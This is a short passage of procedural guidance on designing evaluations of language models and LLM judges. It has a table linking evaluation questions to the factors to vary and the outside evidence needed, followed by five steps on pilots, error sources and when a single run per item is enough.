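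### A short procedure

1. State the question that the evaluation should answer, and find the closest match in this table.

| Question | What to vary | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Will this judge repeat its verdict? | Runs | None |
| Is this particular answer better than that one? | Runs, answer order and wording | Human or known verdicts on similar pairs |
| Which model is better on average? | Questions, judges and wording | Human marks for a sample |
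| Is this judge safe to use as a training reward? | Types of question, and judges | Known correct answers for each type |
| Does this model ever give harmful answers? | Prompts and many answers to each, at the settings users will have | Human checks of flagged answers and some unflagged ones |
| What does this model prefer, or how does it describe itself? | Wording, option order, framing and reverse-keyed items | Observed behaviour, if the claim is about behaviour |

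2. Run a pilot on a few dozen items, with at least three runs and two versions of everything else that could matter. Use fresh contexts and switch off response caching.
3. Compare the sources of error, and spend the remaining calls on the largest one that more calls can reduce.
4. Check a sample against the evidence in the last column, because no amount of repetition can replace it.
5. Use one run per item if the result is an average over many items, the pilot shows that run-to-run noise is small compared with the difference that matters, and nobody will act on individual answers. One run is also enough to show that a failure is possible, provided that the failure occurs and someone confirms it.
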